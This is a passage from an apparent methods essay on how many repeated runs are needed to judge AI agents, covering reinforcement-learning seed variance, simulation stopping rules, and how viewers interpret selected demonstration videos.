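Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with the length of the task, because an early difference has more steps in which to spread. Shi and colleagues say the same of tasks that involve several applications. Neither group measured how variation changes with length while holding the rest of the task constant. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to notice a mistake and recover, so variation could rise or fall with length for a particular agent. Neither coding scaffold shortened or summarised its record of earlier steps, whereas many commercial agents do so on long jobs. A summary that leaves out a different detail in each run might add variation that these experiments could not detect.

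Most of the experiments also gave the agent the same starting state in every run, which excludes differences a customer will meet, such as another account, a changed website or a rephrased request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse after purely cosmetic changes, which suggests that runs in a fixed environment can make an agent look more dependable than it will be in use. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models also did worse when the same request was reworded, with typing errors and abbreviations.

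The experiments ran each task three to ten times, which is enough to show that mixed outcomes are common but not to rule out rare failures on any one task. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Results from one agent may also not apply to another. Podivilov and colleagues did repeated runs of only one model, Gupta and colleagues studied only one product, and Devstral-2 solved almost twice as many tasks in one scaffold as in the other.

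The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of them five times per task. Up to that point, success rates had risen a great deal, but outcome consistency had not reliably improved. A later model may be more consistent, but a higher benchmark score is not enough to show this. Someone who wants to present a run of a new model as typical needs to repeat the task with that model.

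## Lessons from reinforcement learning and simulation models

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced unrepeatable results years before language-model agents came into use. Training the same program twice can produce one agent that plays a game well and another that plays it badly. People who simulate animal populations, tumours or online forums have a similar problem, because their models usually involve chance. Both groups have had to decide how many runs they need to support a claim.

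### Training an agent again and running it again

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a breed of laboratory rat, and each trained agent to one animal. Rats of the same breed differ from each other, and no rat runs a maze exactly the same way twice. Likewise, different training seeds produce different agents, and each agent's scores vary from run to run.

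Suppose that agents trained from different seeds have average scores with a standard deviation of τ, and that the scores of any one agent have a standard deviation of σ between runs. If a tester trains S agents and runs each of them R times, the overall average has a variance of

τ²/S + σ²/(S · R)

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between agents trained with different seeds (τ = 5) and 10 points between runs of the same agent (σ = 10), 100 runs of a single agent estimate the training method's average score with a standard error of 5.1 points. Ten runs of each of ten agents, also 100 in total, reduce the standard error to 1.9 points. More runs of a single agent could never reduce it below 5 points, because they don't show how agents trained with other seeds would perform.

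But for a claim about that one trained agent, 100 runs give a standard error of only 1 point, and τ is irrelevant. A customer evaluating a commercial language model is making this kind of claim, because the developer has already trained the model. Training seeds matter when someone claims that a new training method produces better agents.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measures how much results vary between training seeds, and between tests of the same trained model, for four ways of training a cheap robot arm from demonstrations. With SmolVLA, the seed mainly affected whether the arm started moving at all, apparently because some models had learned to copy the idle period at the start of the demonstrations. Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable on both measures. Its results dipped at 100 demonstrations, but there were only two training seeds for each amount of data, so the dip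 could be chance.

### Ten identical trainings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the TRPO learning algorithm to train a simulated body to run, a task known as HalfCheetah. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test, averaged over the course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

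Ten training runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in about six of these the groups would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance alone. The experiment therefore shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Henderson and colleagues write that it was not uncommon at the time for papers to select the top few training runs from a larger number, or to average fewer than five. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, add that every paper Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did the team's own paper. In one example, they compare two algorithms on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each. A statistical test gave p = 0.031 and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, but the two algorithms actually performed the same. Each training run's score was already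 an average over 100 evaluation episodes, so testing each trained agent more often would not have helped much.

Scores varied even more between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO, using the same network and amount of training. The average scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. Two teams reporting results for "TRPO" could therefore be describing very different configurations.

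### How many trainings are enough

Agarwal and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on Atari games. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most published results on it came from three or five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew small samples from the results to see how much the published scores depended on luck.

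Researchers usually averaged the scores from each game's training runs, then reported the median of the 26 averages. Measuring this median with reasonable certainty took 50 to 100 runs, though many people in the field believed 20 or 30 were enough. Detecting a 25% advantage in score between two algorithms took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% advantage took 100. One published ranking, which placed the algorithm OTR above DER, was probably the wrong way round.

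The median was also biased when there were few training runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median from 5 training runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median from 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average advantage over a rival algorithm. Averaging the results of many papers would not remove this bias if each paper used only 5 training runs.

A small number of training runs can also make an algorithm look more consistent than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds on eight tasks. With 3 seeds, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of the training, so the ranking of the methods remained unclear. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20, because the three training runs happened to give similar results. A presenter who runs an agent three times and gets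 similar results may likewise be wrong to call the agent consistent.

Patterson and colleagues show how too few training runs can mislead, using the learning algorithm DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of training runs produced very poor agents. A set of ten runs will include none of these about 60% of the time (0.95^10), which makes the average too high and the variation too low. In their example, four kinds of confidence interval missed the true average. They found that 20 runs were enough to show the variation and 30 to estimate the average. This seems optimistic, since 20 runs would miss the poor agents 36% of the time and 30 runs 21% of the time.

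In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) checked how often confidence intervals contain the true value. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments, treated the results as the truth, and drew 1,000 smaller datasets of each size from them. They conclude that trustworthy intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. One way of weighting the environments gave valid intervals with far fewer seeds, but those intervals were too wide to distinguish the algorithms.

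Highly cited papers had used one, three or five seeds, so running 100 would take at least twenty times as much computing. Jordan and colleagues doubt that the field will ever have the resources for this. They recommend that researchers rely less on rankings and do more controlled experiments on why an algorithm works, because such experiments can answer useful questions on any budget.

### Averages and the failures they hide

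To summarise results from only a few training runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*. It pools the scores from all games and training runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme games can't dominate it as they can an ordinary average, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than those of the median.

Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for large collections of games, where some are trivial and others almost impossible. They warn that on a single task it may discard the results that matter. In Lunar Lander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, some DQN agents flew away and never came back. In Cliff World, a small number learned to jump off the cliff in every episode. Animal researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform badly because they have identified genes that cause the poor performance, but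 there is no comparable reason to exclude a bad DQN agent.

The effect is even stronger with pass/fail results. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, all its failures fall into the lowest quarter, so the interquartile mean is 100%. If it succeeds in 20%, the interquartile mean is 0%. Summaries of repeated runs of one task should therefore use the ordinary success rate.

Time limits can hide failures too. Patterson and colleagues tested an algorithm called EQRC on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. When they stopped each episode after 200 steps instead of 10,000, the average looked much better and the variation much smaller, because a stuck car could waste only 200 steps. A tight limit on how long a language-model agent can run in a test will likewise make getting stuck look less serious.

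Even a correct average may not match any individual agent's score. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. Most finished with scores of about −450 and some with about −250, while the average was about −425. If those were the only two outcomes, about one agent in eight would score −250 and none would score −425.

To show what a single agent does, they suggest averaging each agent's performance over its whole training and plotting the agent with the median average. In a set of 50 agents, this median agent's performance fluctuated much more during training than the average curve did, because averaging across agents smooths out their ups and downs. A viewer who saw only the average curve would expect steadier progress than a single agent usually makes.

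### The price of a two-point gain

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models, and the same statistics apply. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book based on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training seeds. The middle column uses this figure in the earlier formula for comparing two agents. The last column uses 1.5 points, the typical standard deviation between sweeps of the benchmark for the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues.

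| True difference | Training seeds per method (σ = 5 points) | Sweeps per trained agent (σ = 1.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 2 |
| 3 points | 44 | 4 |
| 2 points | 99 | 9 |

Verma's 5 points come from one person's experiments, but similar values occur elsewhere. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. In its four simulated environments, the average variance in success rate between seeds was 0.0025 to 0.0043, a standard deviation of 5.0 to 6.6 points. The paper reasonably calls this small compared with the differences it examines. But with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, a researcher would need 169 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain.

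Verma warns that only the variation between independent trainings should be used to calculate how many seeds are needed. The score also varies between checkpoints of a single training and is uncertain because the test has a limited number of questions, but neither shows what another seed would give. Reducing the variation can be more efficient than adding seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model stored in 4-bit numbers had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7.

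In 2017, repeating a reinforcement learning experiment meant training the agent again. Checking how a finished language-model agent behaves only requires running it again, which is usually far cheaper. The cost of training was a fairly good reason to use only five seeds, but it doesn't justify showing a single run of an agent that anyone can restart. Claims about training methods have become harder to test with repeated runs, since hardly anyone could afford to train a large language model 99 times.

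### When simulation modellers stop

In an *agent-based model*, many simulated individuals, such as animals or cells, follow rules that usually involve chance. A run often takes little computation, so modellers can do hundreds or thousands. They have developed several criteria for deciding when to stop, which provide different guarantees.

A common approach is to fix the *relative error* of the average. Huang, Morvan and colleagues (2019), in *SPSC*, apply it to a model in which predators hunt prey and the prey eat plants. They made 150 pilot runs and calculated the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of each population at the end. For a relative error of ε at 95% confidence, the number of runs is

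n = (1.96 · s / (ε · x̄))²

The number of prey had a mean of 784 and a standard deviation of 698, and the number of predators had a mean of 129 and a standard deviation of 197. Keeping the error to at most 5% therefore takes 1,219 runs for the prey and 3,600 for the predators, so a modeller who wants both needs 3,600. The number of runs grows with the square of the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean (s/x̄).

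If the pilot estimates are accurate, the average will be within 5% of the true average in about 95% of experiments that follow this rule. The rule also works for an agent's costs. If runs cost 2 dollars on average with a standard deviation of 1 dollar, it takes about 24 runs to estimate the average cost within 20% and 384 to estimate it within 5%. This precision applies only to the average, not to the cost of a single run.

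Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe *consistency analysis*, which looks for a number of runs large enough that another batch of the same size would look much the same. The modeller makes 20 batches of 1 run, 20 of 5, and so on for 50, 100 and 300, a total of 9,120 runs. At each size, the modeller compares the first batch with the other 19. The comparison uses the probability that a random run X from one batch scores higher than a random run Y from the other, with ties counting as half:

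A = P(X > Y) + ½ · P(X = Y)

If A is 0.5, neither batch tends to score higher. The modeller chooses the smallest batch size at which all 19 values lie between 0.44 and 0.56. These limits come from a convention in psychology about what counts as a small difference, and Hamis and colleagues advise modellers to adjust them where necessary. For pass/fail results, the success rates of two batches can differ by up to 12 percentage points within these limits.

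A serious weakness of this method is that, when scores don't tie, the recommended number of runs doesn't depend on how erratic the model is. A depends only on the order of the scores, so its variation between batches from the same model is the same for every model. By a normal approximation, the procedure will recommend 300 runs about two-thirds of the time and 100 runs about a fifth of the time for any model without tied scores. It guarantees that the tested batches ranked similarly, but their averages may still be inaccurate.

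Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, object to using significance tests on simulations because a modeller can make almost any difference statistically significant by adding runs. They propose a *convergence threshold* instead. The modeller starts with at least 30 runs, divides the variance of the outcome by its mean, and multiplies by 100. The modeller recalculates this figure after each further run and stops once it has changed by less than a threshold Ω for a set number of consecutive runs. If there are several outcomes, the last one to settle determines the number of runs.

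With this rule, modellers can give a reason for the number of runs, where many papers just use a round number. Modellers who fix the threshold in advance also have less freedom to stop when the results suit them. But Lofgren and colleagues do not recommend values for the threshold or the number of further runs, and the rule guarantees only that the last few runs changed the figure very little.

A figure can stabilise before it is accurate, because each new run changes it less as the sample grows. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 30 of 60 runs, and the threshold is 1. For pass/fail results, the figure is approximately the failure rate in percent, so one more run would change it by about 0.8. The tester could soon stop, even though the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends almost 13 percentage points to either side.

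Lofgren and colleagues claim that, after the threshold, "additional simulation runs will yield no further insight". This is wrong for rare behaviour, because 60 runs have a 55% chance of missing something that happens 1% of the time. The figure also depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring durations in seconds instead of minutes makes it 60 times as large, so the same threshold becomes much stricter. Watching for the coefficient of variation to settle avoids the problem with units, but not the other two problems.

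### Thirty simulations of one forum

Some modellers now use language models as the individuals in their simulations. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg to criticise most such studies for testing their simulations by whether the results seem believable, and nearly all for reporting a single run. They compare reporting a single run to drawing conclusions from one case study.

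Tomašević and colleagues simulated a technology forum 30 times, for 30 days each, modelled on a section of Voat, a discussion site similar to Reddit. Each simulation started with 50 agents, which all used the same language model but had different ages, interests and political views. The agents had no memory of their own and saw popular posts first. The researchers compared the results with 30 separate months of the real forum.

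| Average per month, with 99% confidence interval | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that start a thread | 593 (577–610) | 569 (495–642) |
| Comments | 904 (880–927) | 733 (601–865) |
| Users | 610 (595–625) | 591 (505–677) |

Repetition showed that the simulated forum had too many comments, 171 more than the real forum. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 47 comments between simulations and 262 between real months. Someone who compared one simulation with one real month could easily have attributed the difference to chance.

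On these measures, a single run would have represented the simulation well, since its number of comments would usually have been within about 10% of the average. But nobody could have known this without the other runs. The small variation is a defect if the aim is to imitate a real forum, whose months differed far more. Part of that gap is expected, because the simulations all began with the same settings, while the real months came from different periods in the forum's history.

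Tomašević and colleagues also had to choose runs for their illustrations. To compare the networks of users, they show simulation 21 next to the real month it matches most closely. For a map of the comments, they use simulation 11, whose comments were the most similar to real ones, with a score of 0.598 against an average of 0.573. That score is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, close to the 2.0 expected for the best of 30 runs. The captions give both selection rules, and the text reports the averages, so readers can see that these are best cases.

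### When no run resembles the average

In a simulated society, a chance event early in a run can affect the rest of it. Tomašević and colleagues note that a single agent's decision to reply can set off a series of further replies or stop one. A process is *path-dependent* when such early events change the probabilities of later ones, so that runs from the same starting point can end differently.

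In a simple model of a forum, the first two posts are one about phones and one about cars. Each new post picks a topic with a probability equal to that topic's share of the posts so far. If the first new post is about phones, the next is twice as likely to be about phones as about cars. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. When the forum has 100 posts, every number of phone posts from 1 to 99 is equally likely. The average number of phone posts over many runs is 50, but only 11% of runs end with between 45 and 55.

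If users favoured the larger topic more strongly, every forum might end up discussing only one topic, phones in half the runs and cars in the other half. The average would then describe an evenly mixed forum, which never occurs. Adding more runs would make the average more precise but no more realistic.

Language-model agents can behave in the same way on ordinary tasks, as the two Django runs suggest. The average over many such runs might be three files opened and half the tests passed, even if no single run came close to either figure.

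A better summary lists the different outcomes and how often each occurred, as Huang and colleagues do for their predator-prey model. In 30,000 runs, all the animals died out in 0.65%, only the predators died out in 1.26%, and both species survived in 98.1%. But it takes many runs to find the rare outcomes. When they grouped runs into batches of 50, only about 10% of the batches contained all three outcomes.

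To find the different outcomes sooner, Huang and colleagues pause each batch of 50 runs at four points. Each time, they sort the runs into 15 groups, keep the run nearest the centre of each group, and copy these until there are 50 again. This gives unusual runs more continuations than they would get by chance. The method doubled the share of batches that included all three outcomes, to about 20%. A tester could try the same with an agent, but would have to save and restore the environment as well as the agent's context.

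In a path-dependent process, one long run cannot replace several separate runs. In the example of phones and cars, each forum's mix of topics changes less and less as posts accumulate. After 10,000 posts the mix is almost fixed, and someone who had watched only one forum might think its mix was typical. Another forum with the same rules and the same two opening posts would settle on a different mix that was just as stable.

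## What people conclude from the runs they are shown

A viewer who knows how many runs a presenter made, and how many succeeded, can work out how much a successful recording shows about an agent's typical behaviour. Viewers usually lack these numbers and may not think to ask for them. Researchers have tested what people conclude from selected examples by showing them a robot arm, game-playing programs, advertisements for investment funds and a simulated household. Only the household consisted of language-model agents, so applying the other results to such agents is an extrapolation.

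### Betting on a robot arm

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single video changes people's confidence in a robot. The researchers showed 326 people three videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle into a bin. Participants started with $10. Before each video, they bet on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. They lost $2 if the bet failed. The researchers counted ratings as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, so scores could range from −5 to 5. After the last video, participants judged the robot's chances once more without betting.

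Participants first watched one of eleven videos, assigned at random. It showed a success, one of five failures, or one of the same five failures followed immediately by a success. Everyone then saw two successes. The five failures were one slip, one lapse and three mistakes. In the slip, the arm pushed the bottle without gripping it. In the lapse, it froze for 15 seconds. In the mistakes, it threw away a thermos instead of the bottle, threw away a stapler, or put a marker pen into a mug. The table gives the average change in score after the first video, with standard errors.

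| First video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 ± 0.84 | +0.23 ± 0.69 |
| Lapse | −2.46 ± 0.87 | +1.60 ± 0.70 |
| Mistake with marker | −1.68 ± 0.82 | +1.13 ± 0.69 |
| Mistake with stapler | −0.67 ± 0.84 | +0.61 ± 0.69 |
| Mistake with thermos | +0.19 ± 0.90 | +1.93 ± 0.71 |
| Success without failure | | +1.31 ± 0.71 |

About thirty people saw each video. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, with a p-value of 0.034 that rises to 0.068 after correcting for the three planned tests. How the video ended had a much clearer effect. Videos that ended in success raised the score by 1.12 on average, and those that ended in failure lowered it by 1.64.

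Violette and colleagues conclude that a success right after a failure has the same effect as a success alone. Their data are compatible with this but do not establish it. The slip followed by a success raised the score by 1.08 less than the plain success did, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −3.0 to +0.9, so the slip may have reduced people's confidence in the robot a lot or not at all.

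The two later successes reversed most of the failure's effect. After them, 95% of participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had first seen only a failure ended with an average score of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. The standard error of this difference is 0.13, so a small effect of the failure remained.

For comparison, a viewer who starts with a uniform prior and treats the videos as independent runs expects a success rate of 3/5 after one failure and two successes, and 4/5 after three successes. A rate of 3/5 justifies betting on the robot, but not being nearly certain of winning. Participants may have had high expectations of robots to begin with. Some also reasoned as if the robot had improved, and one wrote that the error from the first attempt "has been resolved". If an agent's configuration stays the same between runs, no error has been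 fixed, and the order of the runs carries no information.

Violette and colleagues did not test the reverse order, two successes followed by a failure. They mention earlier evidence that people give recent performance more weight, so a reel that opens with a failure and ends with successes might leave a better impression than the same runs in another order.

The experiment could not measure whether the bets were accurate, because the robot had no true success rate. A person operated the arm by remote control to produce each video, and the participants didn't know this.

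### Do viewers allow for selection?

Participants in the robot experiment were not told how the researchers had chosen the videos, so we cannot tell from their bets whether people correct for selection. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) did test this, with investors. A company that manages many mutual funds will have some that did well, if only by luck, and can choose to advertise those. The study first checked whether companies do so, and found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and the 100th percentile for performance. Even the 79th percentile is what one would expect if a company picked three funds at random and advertised the best, since the median rank of the best of three is 0.5^(1/3), or 0.79.

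Koehler and Mercer then ran two experiments. In the first, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to the advertised results as if nobody had selected them (*selection neglect*), except when the advertisement made the selection obvious. The second experiment concerned a large, well-known company. A simple cue about the full set of results from which the advertised ones came (the *sample space*) was enough to correct the neglect, although skill in statistical reasoning also made a difference.

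Koehler and Mercer's explanation is that people understand what selection does but tend not to think about the results they aren't shown. If the same is true of people who watch recordings of agents, a caption such as "best of 20 runs" should help, because it reminds viewers of the other 19.

But investors reading advertisements may differ from people watching agents. A recording shows the agent doing the work step by step, which may feel like more direct evidence than a percentage return. Viewers of product demonstrations may also be more suspicious than investors, because many expect some staging. A viewer who remembers to allow for selection still has to decide by how much, which is hard without knowing how many runs succeeded.

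### What viewers expect in other situations

People who watch a demonstration usually want to know what the agent would do with their own tasks, so they have to generalise from what they see. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways they might do this. A viewer may work out what the agent is trying to achieve and predict whatever serves that goal, or may look for the most similar situation in the demonstration and predict the same action.

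Lage and colleagues showed each of 147 people examples of an agent's choices, either on a grid with rewards and penalties or in a simulator of HIV treatment with the medical names disguised. They then predicted what the agent would do in situations they had not seen. People seemed to generalise from the examples differently in the two settings. In some cases, they predicted better when the researchers had picked examples to suit their way of generalising. In computer simulations, examples picked for one way of generalising usually worked less well for the other.

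Two people can watch the same run and form different expectations of the agent. If it cancels a duplicate order, one may conclude that it protects customers from paying twice, and the other only that it cancels duplicate orders. Repeating the task twenty times would not show which of them is right, but running a related task might, such as one in which a customer has paid the same invoice twice.

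### One run per agent

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two agents people trust more, and shows several hundred viewers one recording of each. Each rating depends on the agent, the particular run and the viewer. Averaging the ratings evens out the differences between viewers but not the effect of the run, because every viewer saw the same run of each agent. Psychologists call this the problem of *stimulus sampling*. Similarly, training an agent from one seed and testing it 100 times doesn't show how agents trained from other seeds would perform.

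If ratings vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ_r and between viewers with a standard deviation of σ_v, and each agent has R runs and n viewers who each rate one run, the difference between the two agents' average ratings has a variance of

2 · (σ_r²/R + σ_v²/n)

Suppose that two equally good agents are rated on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs (σ_r) and 1.5 points between viewers of the same run (σ_v). With one run and 30 viewers per agent, a standard test that ignores variation between runs will report a significant difference about 60% of the time. With 300 viewers per agent, that rises to about 87%. The extra viewers make the wrong conclusion more likely because they measure the difference between the two recordings more precisely.

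Using more runs per agent solves the problem. The standard error of the difference is 0.59 points with ten runs per agent and only three viewers per run, compared with 1.42 points with one run per agent and 300 viewers.

In the robot experiment, Violette and colleagues originally planned to use only the thermos mistake. They added the stapler and the marker after 42% of participants took the thermos mistake for a success. If they had kept only the thermos, they would have found that mistakes do not lower confidence, but with only the marker they would have found a drop of 1.68.

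The scores alone do not prove that the three mistakes differ. The three averages have a standard deviation of 0.94, and sampling error by itself would produce about 0.85. But the 42% is good evidence that viewers understood the thermos video in a way the researchers had not intended. The researchers filmed only one version each of the slip and the lapse. Confidence fell most after the slip, but this may be due to the particular slip they filmed. A robot that drops the bottle just short of the bin might have made a better impression than one that never opens its gripper.

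Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem in *IMPACT*. They simulated a five-hour dinner party in ancient Pompeii, with ten agents based on GPT-5.4 playing the host, guests, servants and other members of the household. They compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the agents moved on according to the clock instead of waiting for the right people to arrive. In the other, they could not choose to wait and always had to prompt someone.

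Each of the 37 viewers picked three events from the party and watched one clip of each event from each version. The researchers drew the clips at random from five complete runs of the full system and two of each reduced version. Viewers rated the full system significantly higher than both reduced versions on all five questions, including how believable the behaviour was.

Because the runs were drawn at random, the researchers could not show only the most flattering one, and no single run decided the result. But two runs are so few that, with the same σ_r of 1 point as before, the difference between the full system and a reduced version would have a standard error of at least 0.84 points (√(1/5 + 1/2)), however many people watched. The statistical analysis accounted for the viewer, the event and the version but not the run, so its p-values do not include the uncertainty from variation between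 runs.

Liu and colleagues also left out the versions that could not get through the evening. This probably did not make the full system look better than it was, because the missing versions worked worst. It would matter more if a presenter left out unfinished runs of the agent being promoted.

### Choosing the moments when a decision matters

Random selection protects viewers from a biased presenter, but it can waste their time. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car that spends an hour stuck in traffic. A recording of that hour is typical of the car's work but shows a buyer very little about how it drives. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, instead picks out the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most.

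It was designed for reinforcement learning agents that estimate how good each action is. The *Q-value* of an action a in a situation s, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues as usual. The importance of the situation is the difference between the best action and the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose that in an empty corridor in Pac-Man, the Q-value is 310 for going left and 300 for going right. The importance is 10, because either choice is fine. Next to a ghost, the Q-value is 300 for running away and 40 for running towards it. The importance is 260, so this moment is much more likely to appear in the summary.

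In Amir and Amir's experiment, the algorithm went through 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each. When it found a situation more important than the least important one it had kept, it replaced that clip with the new one. It left a gap of 50 steps between clips to avoid overlaps, and continued each clip for ten steps after the decision so viewers could see what happened next. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one. This prevents all five clips from showing nearly the same escape from a ghost.

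The importance score in HIGHLIGHTS does not depend on which action the agent takes, so the summary can include blunders as well as good decisions. This is the main difference from best-of-N selection. Amir and Amir draw a similar contrast with scouting agencies' videos of athletes, which often show only successful moves.

Participants watched summaries of Pac-Man agents of varying skill and chose one to play on their behalf. Some summaries showed moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, while others of the same length showed the first five clips of play or five random clips. People chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS and rated its summaries as more helpful, possibly because good and bad players look much alike in uneventful moments, such as moving through an empty corridor. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their choices further.

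Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the number of possible actions. One terrible option is enough to make a situation look important, even if no sensible agent would take it. If four moves have Q-values of 300, 295, 290 and 40, the importance score is 260, although three of the moves are about equally good. A later variant subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which gives 5 in this example.

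Language-model agents don't normally compute Q-values. A tester could estimate a step's importance by restarting the agent from that point many times with each of two actions and comparing the success rates. But measuring each rate to within 10 percentage points can take 96 runs, so this would be practical for only a few steps.

### Choosing what viewers do not yet know

A presenter can also choose demonstrations according to what viewers are likely to get wrong. In *Show Me What You Can Do*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tried this with 202 participants and three simulated robots. After watching four movements of a robot arm, participants marked the points they thought it could reach. They then cleared a table with the robot, and earned the most if they picked up the objects it could not reach.

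The planning method keeps a model of the viewer's beliefs, which at first treats all points alike. Each movement raises the viewer's presumed belief in points near the path of the robot's hand. The method plans the next movement to pass through points that the viewer probably underestimates and to avoid those the viewer probably overestimates.

Gao and colleagues compared these movements with two alternatives. Participants' estimates after seeing the chosen movements were on average 65% more accurate than after movements that reached their targets efficiently, and 32% more accurate than after movements that visited a series of sampled points. Accuracy is the number of points that are both marked and reachable, divided by the number that are marked, reachable or both. The chosen movements also led to better teamwork than the efficient ones, but not significantly better than the sampled ones.

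Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. How easy they found it to tell where the robot could reach correlated only weakly (0.11) with how accurate they were. People who saw the sampled points were more accurate than those who saw the efficient movements, but felt they understood the robot less well. Asking viewers whether a demonstration was clear is therefore a poor test of whether it informed them.

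This is strong evidence for curated demonstrations, but it concerns a property that does not vary between runs. An arm that can reach a point once can reach it again, so one demonstration is enough. A single success by a language-model agent, however, shows only that its success rate is above zero. Curated demonstrations of such agents should work best for showing things that stay fixed, such as which tools the agent can use or what a handover to a human looks like.

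### A single continuous sequence

HIGHLIGHTS cuts runs into pieces, which could make it harder to follow what the agent is doing. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) compared one continuous sequence with ten ways of choosing separate clips, using Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river to reach the lily pads.

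The researchers trained three agents with different weaknesses. The first played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious on the road, and it reached level 2.0. The third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never reached a lily pad. The researchers ran 2,000 test games with each agent to measure its actual performance.

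The analysis covers 77 participants, each of whom judged the three agents side by side in six of the eleven kinds of video. The researchers called the agents "players" in the instructions so that participants would think the agents were human. The continuous sequence lasted up to 80 steps, or about 19 seconds, beginning in a situation the agent valued little and ending in one it valued highly. Most of the other videos had four clips of about five seconds each, so the viewing time was similar.

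The table shows how far participants' views of the agents' relative ability diverged from the test results, for six of the eleven kinds of video. The measure is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Video | Who can reach advanced levels? | Who needs help? |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Most common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Common and rare situations, half each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
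| Most favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Least favourable situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The continuous sequence gave people a good idea of how the agents compared. Participants were also most confident in their answers after watching it and least confident after watching the mixture of six kinds, but confidence did not differ significantly across the eleven kinds of video (p = 0.047, above the stricter threshold used).

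But the same sequence misled participants about how good the middling agent was in absolute terms. Sequeira and Gervasio compared participants' ratings of whether an agent could reach advanced levels with the levels it had actually reached, using another distance from 0 to 1. For this agent, the distance was 0.91 after the continuous sequence and 0.48 after the least favourable situations. The sequence probably misled participants because it always ended well, so they saw the agent get out of trouble but not how often it failed to.

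For the weakest agent, this distance was 0.99 after every kind of video. This figure is weak evidence about the videos, because the agent stayed on level 1 in all 2,000 games and so its results had no spread. Participants' answers always had some spread, which is enough to push the distance close to its maximum.

The result does not support showing a single typical run. The method chose each sequence partly because it ended in a valuable situation, and none of the eleven kinds of video was a complete, unselected game. The stimulus-sampling problem also applies, because each agent was represented by a single sequence, and another sequence from the same agent might have led to a different ranking.

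### When important moments look common

Viewers can learn from curated clips how an agent behaves in a critical situation but be misled about how often such situations arise. In Amir and Amir's experiment, a summary contained 200 steps from 50 games. If a game lasted 1,000 steps, that would be 0.4% of the play. If a ghost catches the agent in two of the summary's five clips, a viewer might conclude that the agent loses two out of five encounters with ghosts, but the clips show only the encounters with the most at stake.

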